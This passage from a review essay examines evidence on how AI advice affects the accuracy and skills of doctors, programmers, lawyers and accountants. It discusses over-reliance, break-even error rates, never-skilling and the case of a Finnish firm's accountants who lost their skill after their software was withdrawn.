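When the list did not contain the right diagnosis, the odds that a doctor's answer stayed the same or got worse were about 46 times higher than when it did. The 95% interval, from 6 to 5,868, reflects how few cases there were. "Stayed the same" includes doctors who were already wrong and doctors who were right and kept their answer, and a list without the correct diagnosis was unlikely to improve anyone's answer. The result therefore shows that the benefit disappeared when the list was wrong, but it is much weaker evidence that the model misled doctors.

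*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) offers a better way to separate over-reliance from mistakes that doctors would have made anyway. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. A diagnostic tool generated suggestions from each conversation as it took place, but the doctors could see them in only 140 of the consultations.

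The tool's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations. Doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of the 51 cases where they saw the suggestion (57%) and in 19 of the 47 where it was hidden (40%). They presumably made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion because the cases the tool got wrong were hard for people too. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, all 29 cases would have looked like over-reliance. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so it could be due to chance.

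Overall, the tool helped. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment, the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it. The trial used difficult cases and barred doctors from looking anything up, which probably made the tool seem more useful than it would be in a normal surgery. The paper's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the tool.

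Accuracy was 44 points higher with the tool in the hardest quarter of cases and 8 points lower in the easiest quarter. Both differences are exaggerated because the researchers defined difficulty by how well the unaided doctors did in the same trial, so some cases counted as hard or easy only because those doctors happened to get them wrong or right. The drop in the easiest cases is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the tool distracts doctors from obvious diagnoses, which would be a real concern.

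### The benefits of correct advice

The best evidence of benefit comes from trials of working tools on real patients, since experiments with planted errors are designed to find harm. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

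If the software had made radiologists complacent enough to miss more cancers overall, more cancers should have appeared before the next screening. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which could be a chance difference but is no sign of net harm. Radiologists may still have missed some cancers because the software missed them, as in the eye-tracking study, while finding others with its help.

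Inexperienced doctors often have the most to gain from correct AI advice, but they are also the most likely to follow wrong advice. Experienced doctors can benefit too. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), a study of detecting collapsed lungs, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases when they had AI. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) cite a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made a correct decision about ten times more likely, while wrong support reduced accuracy below the unaided level. The factor of ten presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

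Some doctors gain little from a model that diagnoses better than they do. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4, now an old model, alongside their usual resources. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test why they gained so little.

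The second explanation would fit a well-documented tendency to distrust algorithms. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies on the subject find that people override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. Teaching doctors to be more suspicious of AI could therefore prevent some errors and cause others. They need to tell good advice from bad, which is much harder than raising or lowering their overall trust in the tool.

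### How often a tool can be wrong and still help

Whether a fallible tool improves accuracy depends on how much doctors gain when it is right, how much they lose when it is wrong, and how often each happens. Suppose that doctors diagnose 75% of patients correctly on their own, 90% when the tool gives right advice and 40% when it gives wrong advice. These numbers are invented. If the tool errs in a share *e* of cases, the doctors' accuracy with it is:

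90(1 − *e*) + 40*e* = 90 − 50*e* per cent

This equals 75% when *e* is 15/50, or 30%. The tool helps below that error rate and harms above it.

| Tool's error rate | Doctors' accuracy with the tool | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87.5% | +12.5 points |
| 10% | 85% | +10 points |
| 20% | 80% | +5 points |
| 30% | 75% | 0 |
| 40% | 70% | −5 points |

More generally, if *U* is unaided accuracy, *R* is accuracy with right advice and *W* is accuracy with wrong advice, the break-even error rate is (*R* − *U*)/(*R* − *W*). In the example, right advice raises accuracy by 15 points and wrong advice lowers it by 35, so three wrong recommendations cancel the benefit of seven right ones.

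The formula assumes that doctors working alone would do equally well on the cases the tool gets right and those it gets wrong, but the Spanish results suggest they would not. If unaided doctors would correctly diagnose only 50% of the cases the tool gets wrong, wrong advice would lower their accuracy on those cases by 10 percentage points instead of 35, and the break-even rate would rise to 60%. This may partly explain why the Spanish tool improved accuracy even though its top suggestion was wrong in more than a third of consultations.

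An acceptable average can also hide harm to particular patients. The tool might err in 10% of cases overall but in half the cases in a group that makes up a tenth of patients. With the original numbers, doctors would then diagnose 85% of all patients correctly but only 65% of that group, which is ten percentage points lower than without the tool.

Tools in clinical use should err much less often than the ones in these experiments, but doctors may also catch a smaller share of the errors. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, a doctor who rarely sees the tool fail gets little practice at spotting its errors. Dratsch and colleagues established trust with only ten correct ratings, whereas a doctor in a clinic may see hundreds in a row. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that the proportion of cancers in a reading list may subconsciously shift a radiologist's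 threshold for flagging an image. The rarity of AI errors could similarly shift a doctor's threshold for questioning the tool's advice.

If so, doctors' accuracy when given wrong advice is not fixed at 40%. If it dropped to 20% for a tool that errs in only 2% of cases, then among 10,000 patients, 200 would get wrong advice and doctors would misdiagnose 160 of them. Overall accuracy would still be 88.6%, far better than without the tool, but doctors would be a poor safeguard for those 200 patients. However, doctors may check more carefully when real patients are at stake. None of these experiments compared rare errors with frequent ones, so the size of the effect is unknown.

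### Whether explanations help doctors catch errors

Experiments give some support to Sánchez's doubts about explanations. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested one kind of explanation with 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. They diagnosed two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased model. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the participants also saw the explanation, a heatmap of the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

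Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. It changed as follows:

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped slightly, but most of the harm remained. Without heatmaps, the break-even share of cases handled with a biased model is 2.9/(2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%. A clinician who used a biased model for more than that share of cases, and the standard model for the rest, would do better with no AI.

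Some of the heatmaps contained clues, highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in old age. But a heatmap shows only where a model found its evidence, so a clinician had to notice that the model was relying on the bones, realise that bone density is little help in diagnosing pneumonia and guess that the model was using age as a shortcut. Even with an ordinary model, such explanations may add little. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heatmap-style explanations. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant.

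Explanations in words might be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong advice followed |
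|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, briefly justified | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise errors. That is plausible in comparison with the list, which may have seemed so complete that radiologists stopped considering other possibilities. But radiologists rejected wrong advice about as often when it came with little or no explanation. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have led to better results than the single diagnosis because GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned this way, and because radiologists followed its correct advice more readily (91–94% of the time, compared with 81–90%).

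When the researchers considered only the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning had no significant effect. The figures for wrong advice are also uncertain, because GPT-4 made only four to seven errors in each format, and not always on the same cases. In the Chinese study, doctors who had already seen the list of diagnoses also did not improve significantly after reading the model's reasoning.

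Like other explanations, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but it gives the doctor an argument to compare with medical knowledge.

Another approach is to tell doctors when to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors were also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and saw a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

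The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which helped. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to detect. In real use, models trained on similar data could make the same mistake, and a green light would then make a doctor more likely to accept it.

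## Learning a profession with AI, and practising without it

The endoscopists in the Polish study had decades of experience before polyp-detection software was introduced. If their skill did lapse, they could practise until it came back, and their old records would show how well they used to perform. A doctor who trains with the software from the first day has no earlier unaided skill to recover. The hospital also has no record of how well that doctor works alone, so a lack of unaided skill may go unnoticed until the software fails.

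### How a skill might fail to form

*AI-induced never-skilling in medical education* (2026), an article in *Nature Medicine* by Ke, Jin and colleagues, argues that AI could prevent medical students from acquiring skills they need. As Cottingham (2026) summarises the argument in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, students may never develop clinical reasoning if AI supplies the answers. They may not learn when to trust the tool and when to check it. They may also stop monitoring their own thinking, and if they no longer notice when they are uncertain, they are unlikely to realise that they lack a skill.

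Medical students are poor judges of their own ability even without AI. In a study cited by Tsim and colleagues, 95–98% of 157 first-year students overestimated how well they had questioned and examined virtual patients. Mistakes normally show students where they are weak, and a tool that prevents or quietly corrects those mistakes takes that lesson away. Tsim and colleagues also cite a survey in which 85.5% of graduate medical trainees used AI for clinical decisions, writing or research, but 97.1% had received no formal instruction.

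Cline (2026) makes a similar argument about law, where juniors become competent through years of supervised drafting and research, much of which language models can now do. Juniors may also learn less from their seniors. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of how AI affects junior software developers, found in 12 of its 13 interviews that juniors no longer needed to ask senior colleagues how to implement something, because AI had already told them. They still asked about business rules and system design. Most interviewees thought that people learned less deeply with AI.

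*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) discusses two studies of medical students that come closest to a test of never-skilling in medicine. In one, Teng and colleagues gave 111 students 25 exam questions with correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The correct explanations did not improve the students' accuracy. The misleading ones reduced it, and students who saw them tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. The study shows that students are easily misled, but a single test cannot show whether they would fail to learn over several years.

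In the other study, Xin and colleagues followed 372 senior medical students through a year of hospital placements, where they used AI under supervision. Students who engaged more with the tools later reported a better understanding of AI, and those who reported a better understanding tended to score higher for critical thinking. However, the students rated themselves, and the keenest may have put more effort into all their work, not only into using AI.

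### Programmers learning a new library

The controlled experiments on learning come from programming, arithmetic, reading and law, so they apply to doctors only by analogy. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to all of them. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

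The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. A 95% interval calculated from the reported effect size runs from about 4 to 27 percentage points, so the harm could be slight or severe. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

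The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which was probably useful practice. Programmers also need to be able to find errors to check code written by AI.

Of the 52 participants, whom Anthropic describes as mostly junior, 29 had been coding for at least seven years. The AI users scored lower on average at every level of experience. Experienced professionals may therefore also fail to learn something new if a tool does it for them, although they have other skills to fall back on.

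Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI users and sorted 24 of them by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | Participants | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
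| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group that had no AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so the result doesn't show that trainees only need to ask for explanations. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents, which can write whole programs with hardly any questions from the user.

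The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it could not show whether the gap would last. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 55 students and a second test 48 hours later. By then, 41% of those who had used AI could not recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. But remembering a line is a poor measure of programming skill, and people tend to remember what they typed themselves. The students without AI had also spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks.

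### Giving up sooner without AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants had an AI assistant that already had the answers, and the rest worked without it. After 10 to 15 minutes at most, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip a problem, and a wrong answer did not reduce their pay.

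| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever using AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. In all, they excluded 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so more of the weakest remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they selected participants using a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

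In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. Those people solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for people who never had AI. The three groups had done about equally well at the start, so weaker skill at fractions is less likely to explain the gap, but the people who asked for answers may still have been less willing to make an effort.

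The AI users had missed some practice and may have come to expect quick answers, but they can't have forgotten how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately, so the effect might have worn off within hours. Doctors also have much stronger reasons to persist than people doing a short online task. The more relevant finding for trainees is that working through problems is poor practice if someone else supplies the answers.

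### Patent lawyers over three months

A field experiment in patent drafting comes closer to professional training. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the economist David Autor and six Google researchers followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms, 91 of whom completed the study. As planned in the study's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the lawyers in the AI group received training and used a specialised drafting tool in their daily work. Independent raters scored the lawyers' work on set tasks without knowing who had the tool.

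With AI, the lawyers' drafts were 0.34 standard deviations better after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90. The 90-day gain would move an average draft to about the 65th percentile. At 90 days, everyone also reviewed and corrected a patent draft without AI. A Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports that senior lawyers who had used the tool did 0.45 standard deviations better on this task than seniors who had not. Juniors, with less than seven years' experience, had gained the most in drafting with AI but showed no average gain without it. Their scores were also more spread out.

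Juniors who had used the tool for three months did about as well as those who had worked without it, so this does not mean that they stopped learning. The result is very imprecise, because only 24 juniors completed the unaided review and 7 of them were in the group without AI. The standard error of the difference is about √(1/17 + 1/7) = 0.45 standard deviations, so the 95% interval extends roughly 0.9 in each direction. The juniors could have gained as much as the seniors did, or lost that much. The small sample is one reason to want an independent study with more juniors, and another is that Google paid for the experiment and supplied the tool.

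The result for senior lawyers is more encouraging, and it makes sense because an experienced lawyer can compare the tool's draft with hundreds of others and learn from the differences. A beginner may not be able to tell which differences matter.

A trial with about 100 law students gave a more hopeful result for beginners. Some used AI to pull together legal sources, then everyone applied the law to a client's problem without AI. Those who had used AI still did better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. But both tasks concerned the same legal question, and the AI group started the second with a better summary of the sources, so they may not have become better at legal reasoning in general. In a reply published on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), the researchers acknowledged that the artificial set-up might partly explain the result. To find out whether the students'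 general legal reasoning had improved, they would need to test them on an unfamiliar area of law.

### Help that leaves the work to the learner

AI does not always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Those who had been able to use an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher when tested without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was largest among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

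As in the programming experiment, participants chose how to use the assistant. Experiments that assign people to different versions of a tool provide better evidence. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which secondary-school pupils practised maths with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version designed to guide pupils through the problems reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. Tools for trainees should therefore probably give hints before answers, though no comparable trial has tested this on doctors or lawyers in training.

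### What hospitals could borrow from pilots

Autopilots do most of the flying on a typical airline flight, so pilots return regularly to a simulator, where they fly by hand, rehearse emergencies and must satisfy an examiner. Regulators have also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights in suitable conditions. Pilots learn to fly manually before they rely on the autopilot, and the simulator lets them make mistakes without endangering passengers.

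Regular sessions without AI would be the closest equivalent in a hospital, but some would involve real patients. If a clinic that performs 1,000 colonoscopies a year switched the software off for one in ten, it might miss adenomas in about eight patients a year that it would have found with the software on, judging by the pooled trials that Zhou cites. Radiologists could avoid this harm by practising on old scans with known outcomes. Endoscopists could practise on recorded videos, but these would not teach them to steer the camera or look behind a fold.

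There is little evidence that practice sessions without AI work. The Polish endoscopists had frequent days without AI, yet their detection rate was lower on those days. Those days were part of a trial of the software and not designed as practice, so sessions with feedback might do more good. Hospitals would also have to make sure that people worked unaided. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the next pilot despite stricter warnings.

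Another proposal is for professionals to record their own judgement before they see the tool's advice. This would make trainees practise on every case and give the hospital a continuous record of their unaided performance without harming patients. Sketchy, a company that sells medical training, offers a diagnostic exercise that withholds the correct answer until learners commit to their own reasoning, but it presents this as a design principle and gives no evidence that learners do better. Busy trainees who know that advice is coming could also enter a first answer without much thought. The method suits a radiologist reading a scan much better than an endoscopist, who sees the software's box as soon as a polyp comes into view.

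The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has issued the most detailed guidance for one of the specialties discussed here. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, sets out six statements, each supported by at least 90% of voters. According to these, endoscopists should have basic competence in standard procedures before using AI, understand how it works, receive practical training with approved systems, know about automation bias and the opposite tendency to distrust algorithms, and not rely on AI alone. Clinics should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI. Mori and colleagues add that a period without AI might be necessary to see how it affects endoscopists' own ability, and that clinics could withdraw a system that causes harm.

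These precautions are sensible, but they rest on expert opinion because the society found no prospective studies of such training. Monitoring would also be a weak safeguard for individual doctors. If an endoscopist performed 100 unaided colonoscopies before AI arrived and 100 afterwards, the margin of error on the change in adenoma detection rate would be about 12 percentage points, twice the fall seen in Poland. A clinic could pool its endoscopists' results to detect a general decline, but it would struggle to tell which of them needed more practice. Trainees have no results from before AI arrived, so their hospital would have to compare them with a fixed standard.

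It is also unclear when trainees should start using AI. Mori and colleagues require basic competence first but say there is too little evidence to recommend when training should introduce AI. Nan Liu, whose team Cottingham credits with the three-part account of never-skilling, wants medical students to show that they can reason independently before they use AI as a clinical tool. They would then practise finding and correcting its errors, and later learn when to rely on it. The University of Cincinnati already uses AI exercises from the first year of medical school. Laurah Turner, who leads that work, argues that AI can build skills if it makes students think. Both approaches sound reasonable, and a trial comparing them would be worthwhile.

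An unaided exam could at least reveal a missing skill before someone qualifies. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied 10,419 competitive programmers on a practice site that does not prevent AI use, and linked them to supervised contests that ban it. The patterns suggest that people who use AI to add to their practice get through the qualifying rounds, while those who use it as a substitute are screened out. Yao did not assign anyone to practise in a particular way, so other differences may explain who qualified. An unaided exam would not teach the skill, but trainees who knew it was coming would have a reason to learn it.

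### Skills that may no longer matter

All of these safeguards take time, and some of the skills they protect may not be worth keeping. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) notes that satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their way. Most drivers are still better off with it. Ong and colleagues recall that calculators raised fears about mathematical ability in the 1960s. Schools went on teaching the core skills and gave more attention to reasoning, and the fears proved unfounded.

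Software engineers may be going through a similar change. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers report that when they use AI, they learn fewer programming languages and read less documentation, but get better at designing systems and directing AI agents. The paper calls for research into what engineers still need to know. Without an answer, it is hard to tell a harmful loss of skill from a sensible change in how people spend their time.

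Surgeons have long had a similar argument about keyhole surgery, in which they operate through small cuts using a camera. It has replaced open surgery for many routine operations, so trainees get less practice at open surgery. If keyhole surgery is better for a patient, it would be wrong to perform an open operation just to train someone. But a surgeon may have to switch to open surgery because of heavy bleeding or unclear anatomy, and those cases tend to be difficult.

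How much a missing skill matters depends on how often the tool is absent or wrong. Take the invented doctors from the earlier break-even calculation, and suppose that doctors who trained with AI do just as well as them with right advice but 25 points worse when the tool is wrong or absent. If the tool is unavailable in a share *a* of cases and wrong in a share *e* of the rest, their overall accuracy will be lower by:

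25 × (*a* + (1 − *a*)*e*) percentage points

If a tool is unavailable in 1% of cases and wrong in 2% of the rest, diagnostic accuracy falls by 0.7 percentage points, or about 7 extra wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients. A hospital might reasonably accept this loss if trainees used the time saved to learn something more valuable. If both figures are 10%, the loss is nearly 5 points, which would be much harder to justify.

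The objection is therefore strongest for tools that, like calculators, are very reliable and always available. A diagnostic tool may not meet both conditions, and a hospital can lose access to it through a technical failure or a change of supplier. Even a rare failure could be serious if it affected every doctor in a hospital at once and none of them could work without the tool. Organisations also give up software for other reasons, as happened with a group of accountants.

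The objection fails when people need the skill to check the tool. Ong and colleagues point out that AI is moving into judgement and interpretation, which are central to a doctor's expertise, so the comparison with calculators is imperfect. How much skill a check requires depends on the error. An endoscopist can reject a false alarm just by recognising that the marked tissue is normal, but catching a polyp that the software has missed means searching the bowel as carefully as if there were no software.

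Hospitals can make up for some lost skill by comparing a tool's output with what later happens to patients, which is how researchers found the sepsis model's failings. These comparisons can help improve the next version or persuade a hospital to stop using the tool, but they come too late for a patient whose doctor could not tell that the tool's advice was wrong.

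## Accountants who lost their software

In 2015, a Finnish accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees stopped using a program that had done one of its most complicated jobs for years. The accountants then had to do the job themselves, and several found that they couldn't. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) returned to it with more interviews and an explanation of how the accountants lost the skill.

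The program, which was not AI, applied tax and accounting rules to figures the accountants entered. It did more of the work than a decision-support system normally does, but the accountants were still legally responsible for the results, much like a doctor who signs off an AI's reading of a scan. The firm withdrew the program completely, which gave the researchers a rare chance to see how people managed without it.

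### What the software did

The program managed fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machines, which a company keeps for years. Accountants spread the cost of an asset over its useful life (depreciation), but the amount in the company's accounts can differ from the amount it deducts for tax. Suppose a machine costs €100,000. The accounts might write off €10,000 a year for ten years, while the tax return deducts 25% of the remaining value each year. The tax deductions are €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second, so after two years they total €23,750 more than the amount written off in the accounts. Someone has to track this difference for every asset, or it becomes hard to work out later why the two sets of figures differ.

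Finnish tax guidance gives little practical advice on this, so accountants learn mainly by doing it. With the program, they only had to enter each asset's price and choose a depreciation method. The program calculated both sets of figures, allocated the difference and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. It also supplied explanations for entries that the tax office was likely to query, and one accountant pasted these into her replies. The firm used the program for seven years (2008 to 2015) according to the later paper, but for "over a decade" according to the 2018 paper.

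The program still worked, but managers removed it because they wanted a single accounting system for the whole company. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, and the managers did not realise how much the accountants depended on the old one. The accountants could not tell them everything the new system needed because they did not know everything the old one did. One function that the managers left out as a "luxury feature" turned out to allocate the differences between the accounts and the tax return.

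### What the accountants could no longer do

The accountants now had to work in Excel. They struggled to calculate depreciation in complicated cases, reconcile the accounts with the tax figures and fill in the tax forms. When the head of the unit asked one of them where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report.

Months later, clients and the tax office began to ask why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences for two years, according to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The firm had to pay consultants from the old program's vendor to trace the missing entries and correct the reports.

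To recover, the accountants opened old client files in the program and worked backwards from its figures to its rules. They studied the manual and tax law, solved example cases together and wrote instructions for one another. The firm sent them on outside courses and made attendance compulsory, which it had not done before. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving, and the firm later automated some of the repetitive work again.

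The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people between 2016 and 2020. Thirteen worked at the firm, two at the software company and one at the national association of accounting firms. Only four had experienced the loss of skill themselves. The researchers relied on people's memories, did not test anyone's skills and had no similar firm for comparison.

"Deskilling" also describes only part of what happened. Two of the four had joined the department around the time the program arrived, and the 2018 paper reports that one accountant had never done the work by hand, which makes hers a case of never-skilling. The firm had also relied on one "key user" to keep up with the rules and teach everyone else, and that person left soon after the decision to drop the program. Some of the disruption came from that departure, and some from a badly specified replacement for the program.

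It is unclear whether the firm would have been better off without the program. It saved the accountants a great deal of time for seven years, but the researchers give no figures for that saving or for the cost of the recovery. According to *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024), the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. Letting a skill lapse can be sensible if an organisation plans to keep the software, but this firm removed the software without noticing that its accountants had lost the skill.

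### Why nobody noticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a loop. Managing fixed assets by hand is tedious. People can make it easier by getting better at it, which takes years, or by handing it to software, which helps at once. The accountants handed it over, with these effects:

1. Reliance lowered their attention. The program was so dependable that they stopped following its calculations, keeping up with tax law and checking its reports. One accountant tuned out during training because the program would take care of any new rules anyway.
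2. Lower attention weakened their skills and also hid the loss. The reports were still correct and the tax office rarely complained, so the accountants had no mistakes to learn from.
3. The hidden loss increased their reliance. The less they understood, the harder it would have been to do or check the work by hand, and the more they needed the program.

Managers went through a similar process. They saw the time saved and no sign of trouble, so they had little reason to insist on training. Only the key user had to attend outside courses, and nobody assessed the others.

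The first step has the best support, because the accountants described it themselves. The third is mostly inference. Once the accountants had learned to use the program, it did nearly all the work, so their reliance had little room to grow. The researchers also could not establish when the skills disappeared. They presented their account to practising accountants, who found it relevant and easy to understand. This response makes the account more plausible, but it does not test whether each step causes the next.

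The program could explain its calculations at the press of a key, but the accountants rarely used this feature. The researchers think it may even have encouraged them to rely on the program, because they knew they could look up an explanation if they needed one.

### The theory of technology dominance

The accounting researchers Arnold and Sutton had predicted this kind of loss in 1998 in their theory of technology dominance. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates the theory's eight propositions. The first four concern when people rely on a decision aid. Beginners rely on it most. Experienced people rely on it more when the task is complex, and when they also know the aid well and it suits the way they think.

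According to the next two propositions, an aid should improve the decisions of people whose expertise matches its own, while people with less expertise risk deciding worse. The medical experiments support this only in part, because inexperienced doctors often gained the most when the advice was correct. The last two propositions are that continued use deskills auditors, and that a profession that depends on such aids for long enough advances its own knowledge more slowly.

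The accountants' case fits the theory fairly well. Even a woman with 15 years at the firm relied heavily on the program, as Arnold and Sutton would expect for a complex task and a familiar tool. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also explain how the loss of skill stays hidden and how managers contribute to it. But Sutton and colleagues propose that experienced users lose more skill when a system is less transparent. The accountants lost the skill even though their program was fairly transparent, so transparency may help only if people have a reason to examine how the system works.

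Sutton and colleagues treat the case as support for their theory and say the staff had fallen to the level of "advanced novices". The interviews can't establish this, because nobody tested the accountants and some had little of the skill to begin with.

Two older studies that Sutton and colleagues cite did measure performance. In McCall and colleagues (2008), some management accountants learned with a computerised knowledge system and others with printed materials. Those who used the system did better on projects during the course but worse several weeks later, when neither group could look anything up. Dowling and colleagues (2008) asked auditors to identify risks by hand. Auditors from firms whose software tightly controlled how they worked did worse than those from firms with more flexible software. The firms may also have differed in hiring and training, so the first study is better evidence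 of cause.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also cite two studies with contrary findings. Sayed found no deskilling among employees using company-wide planning software. Orellana found that people knew less about the task but more about the system, though such knowledge is useful only until the system is replaced.

### Lock-in as a cost of leaving AI

The accountants went back to manual work because their managers gave them no choice. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, uses a mathematical model to ask whether people would go back by themselves. In its simplest form, the model has these variables:

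- *s* is a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and also the value of their work without AI.
- *b* is the value of work done with AI, which is the same whatever the user's skill.
- λ is the speed at which skills change. Skill rises at a rate of λ(1 − *s*) when people work alone and falls at a rate of λ*s* when they use AI.
- *r* is how often people reconsider whether to use AI. Each time, they look at a randomly chosen peer and are more likely to copy someone whose work is worth more.
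- ρ = 2λ/*r* compares the speed of learning with the speed at which people change their minds.

If differences in value sway people only slightly, the condition for lock-in is:

ρ/(1 + ρ) < *b* < 1

Within this range, a population of experts would not adopt AI, but a population that already relied on it would not give it up. The upper limit is 1, the value of an expert's work, because experts gain from AI only if *b* is higher. The lower limit depends on how much skill people regain before they return to AI.

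Suppose that people reconsider once a week (*r* = 1) and that λ is 0.2 per week, which makes ρ 0.4. Everyone uses AI and has lost their skill, and AI-assisted work is worth 0.6. One person then decides to work alone:

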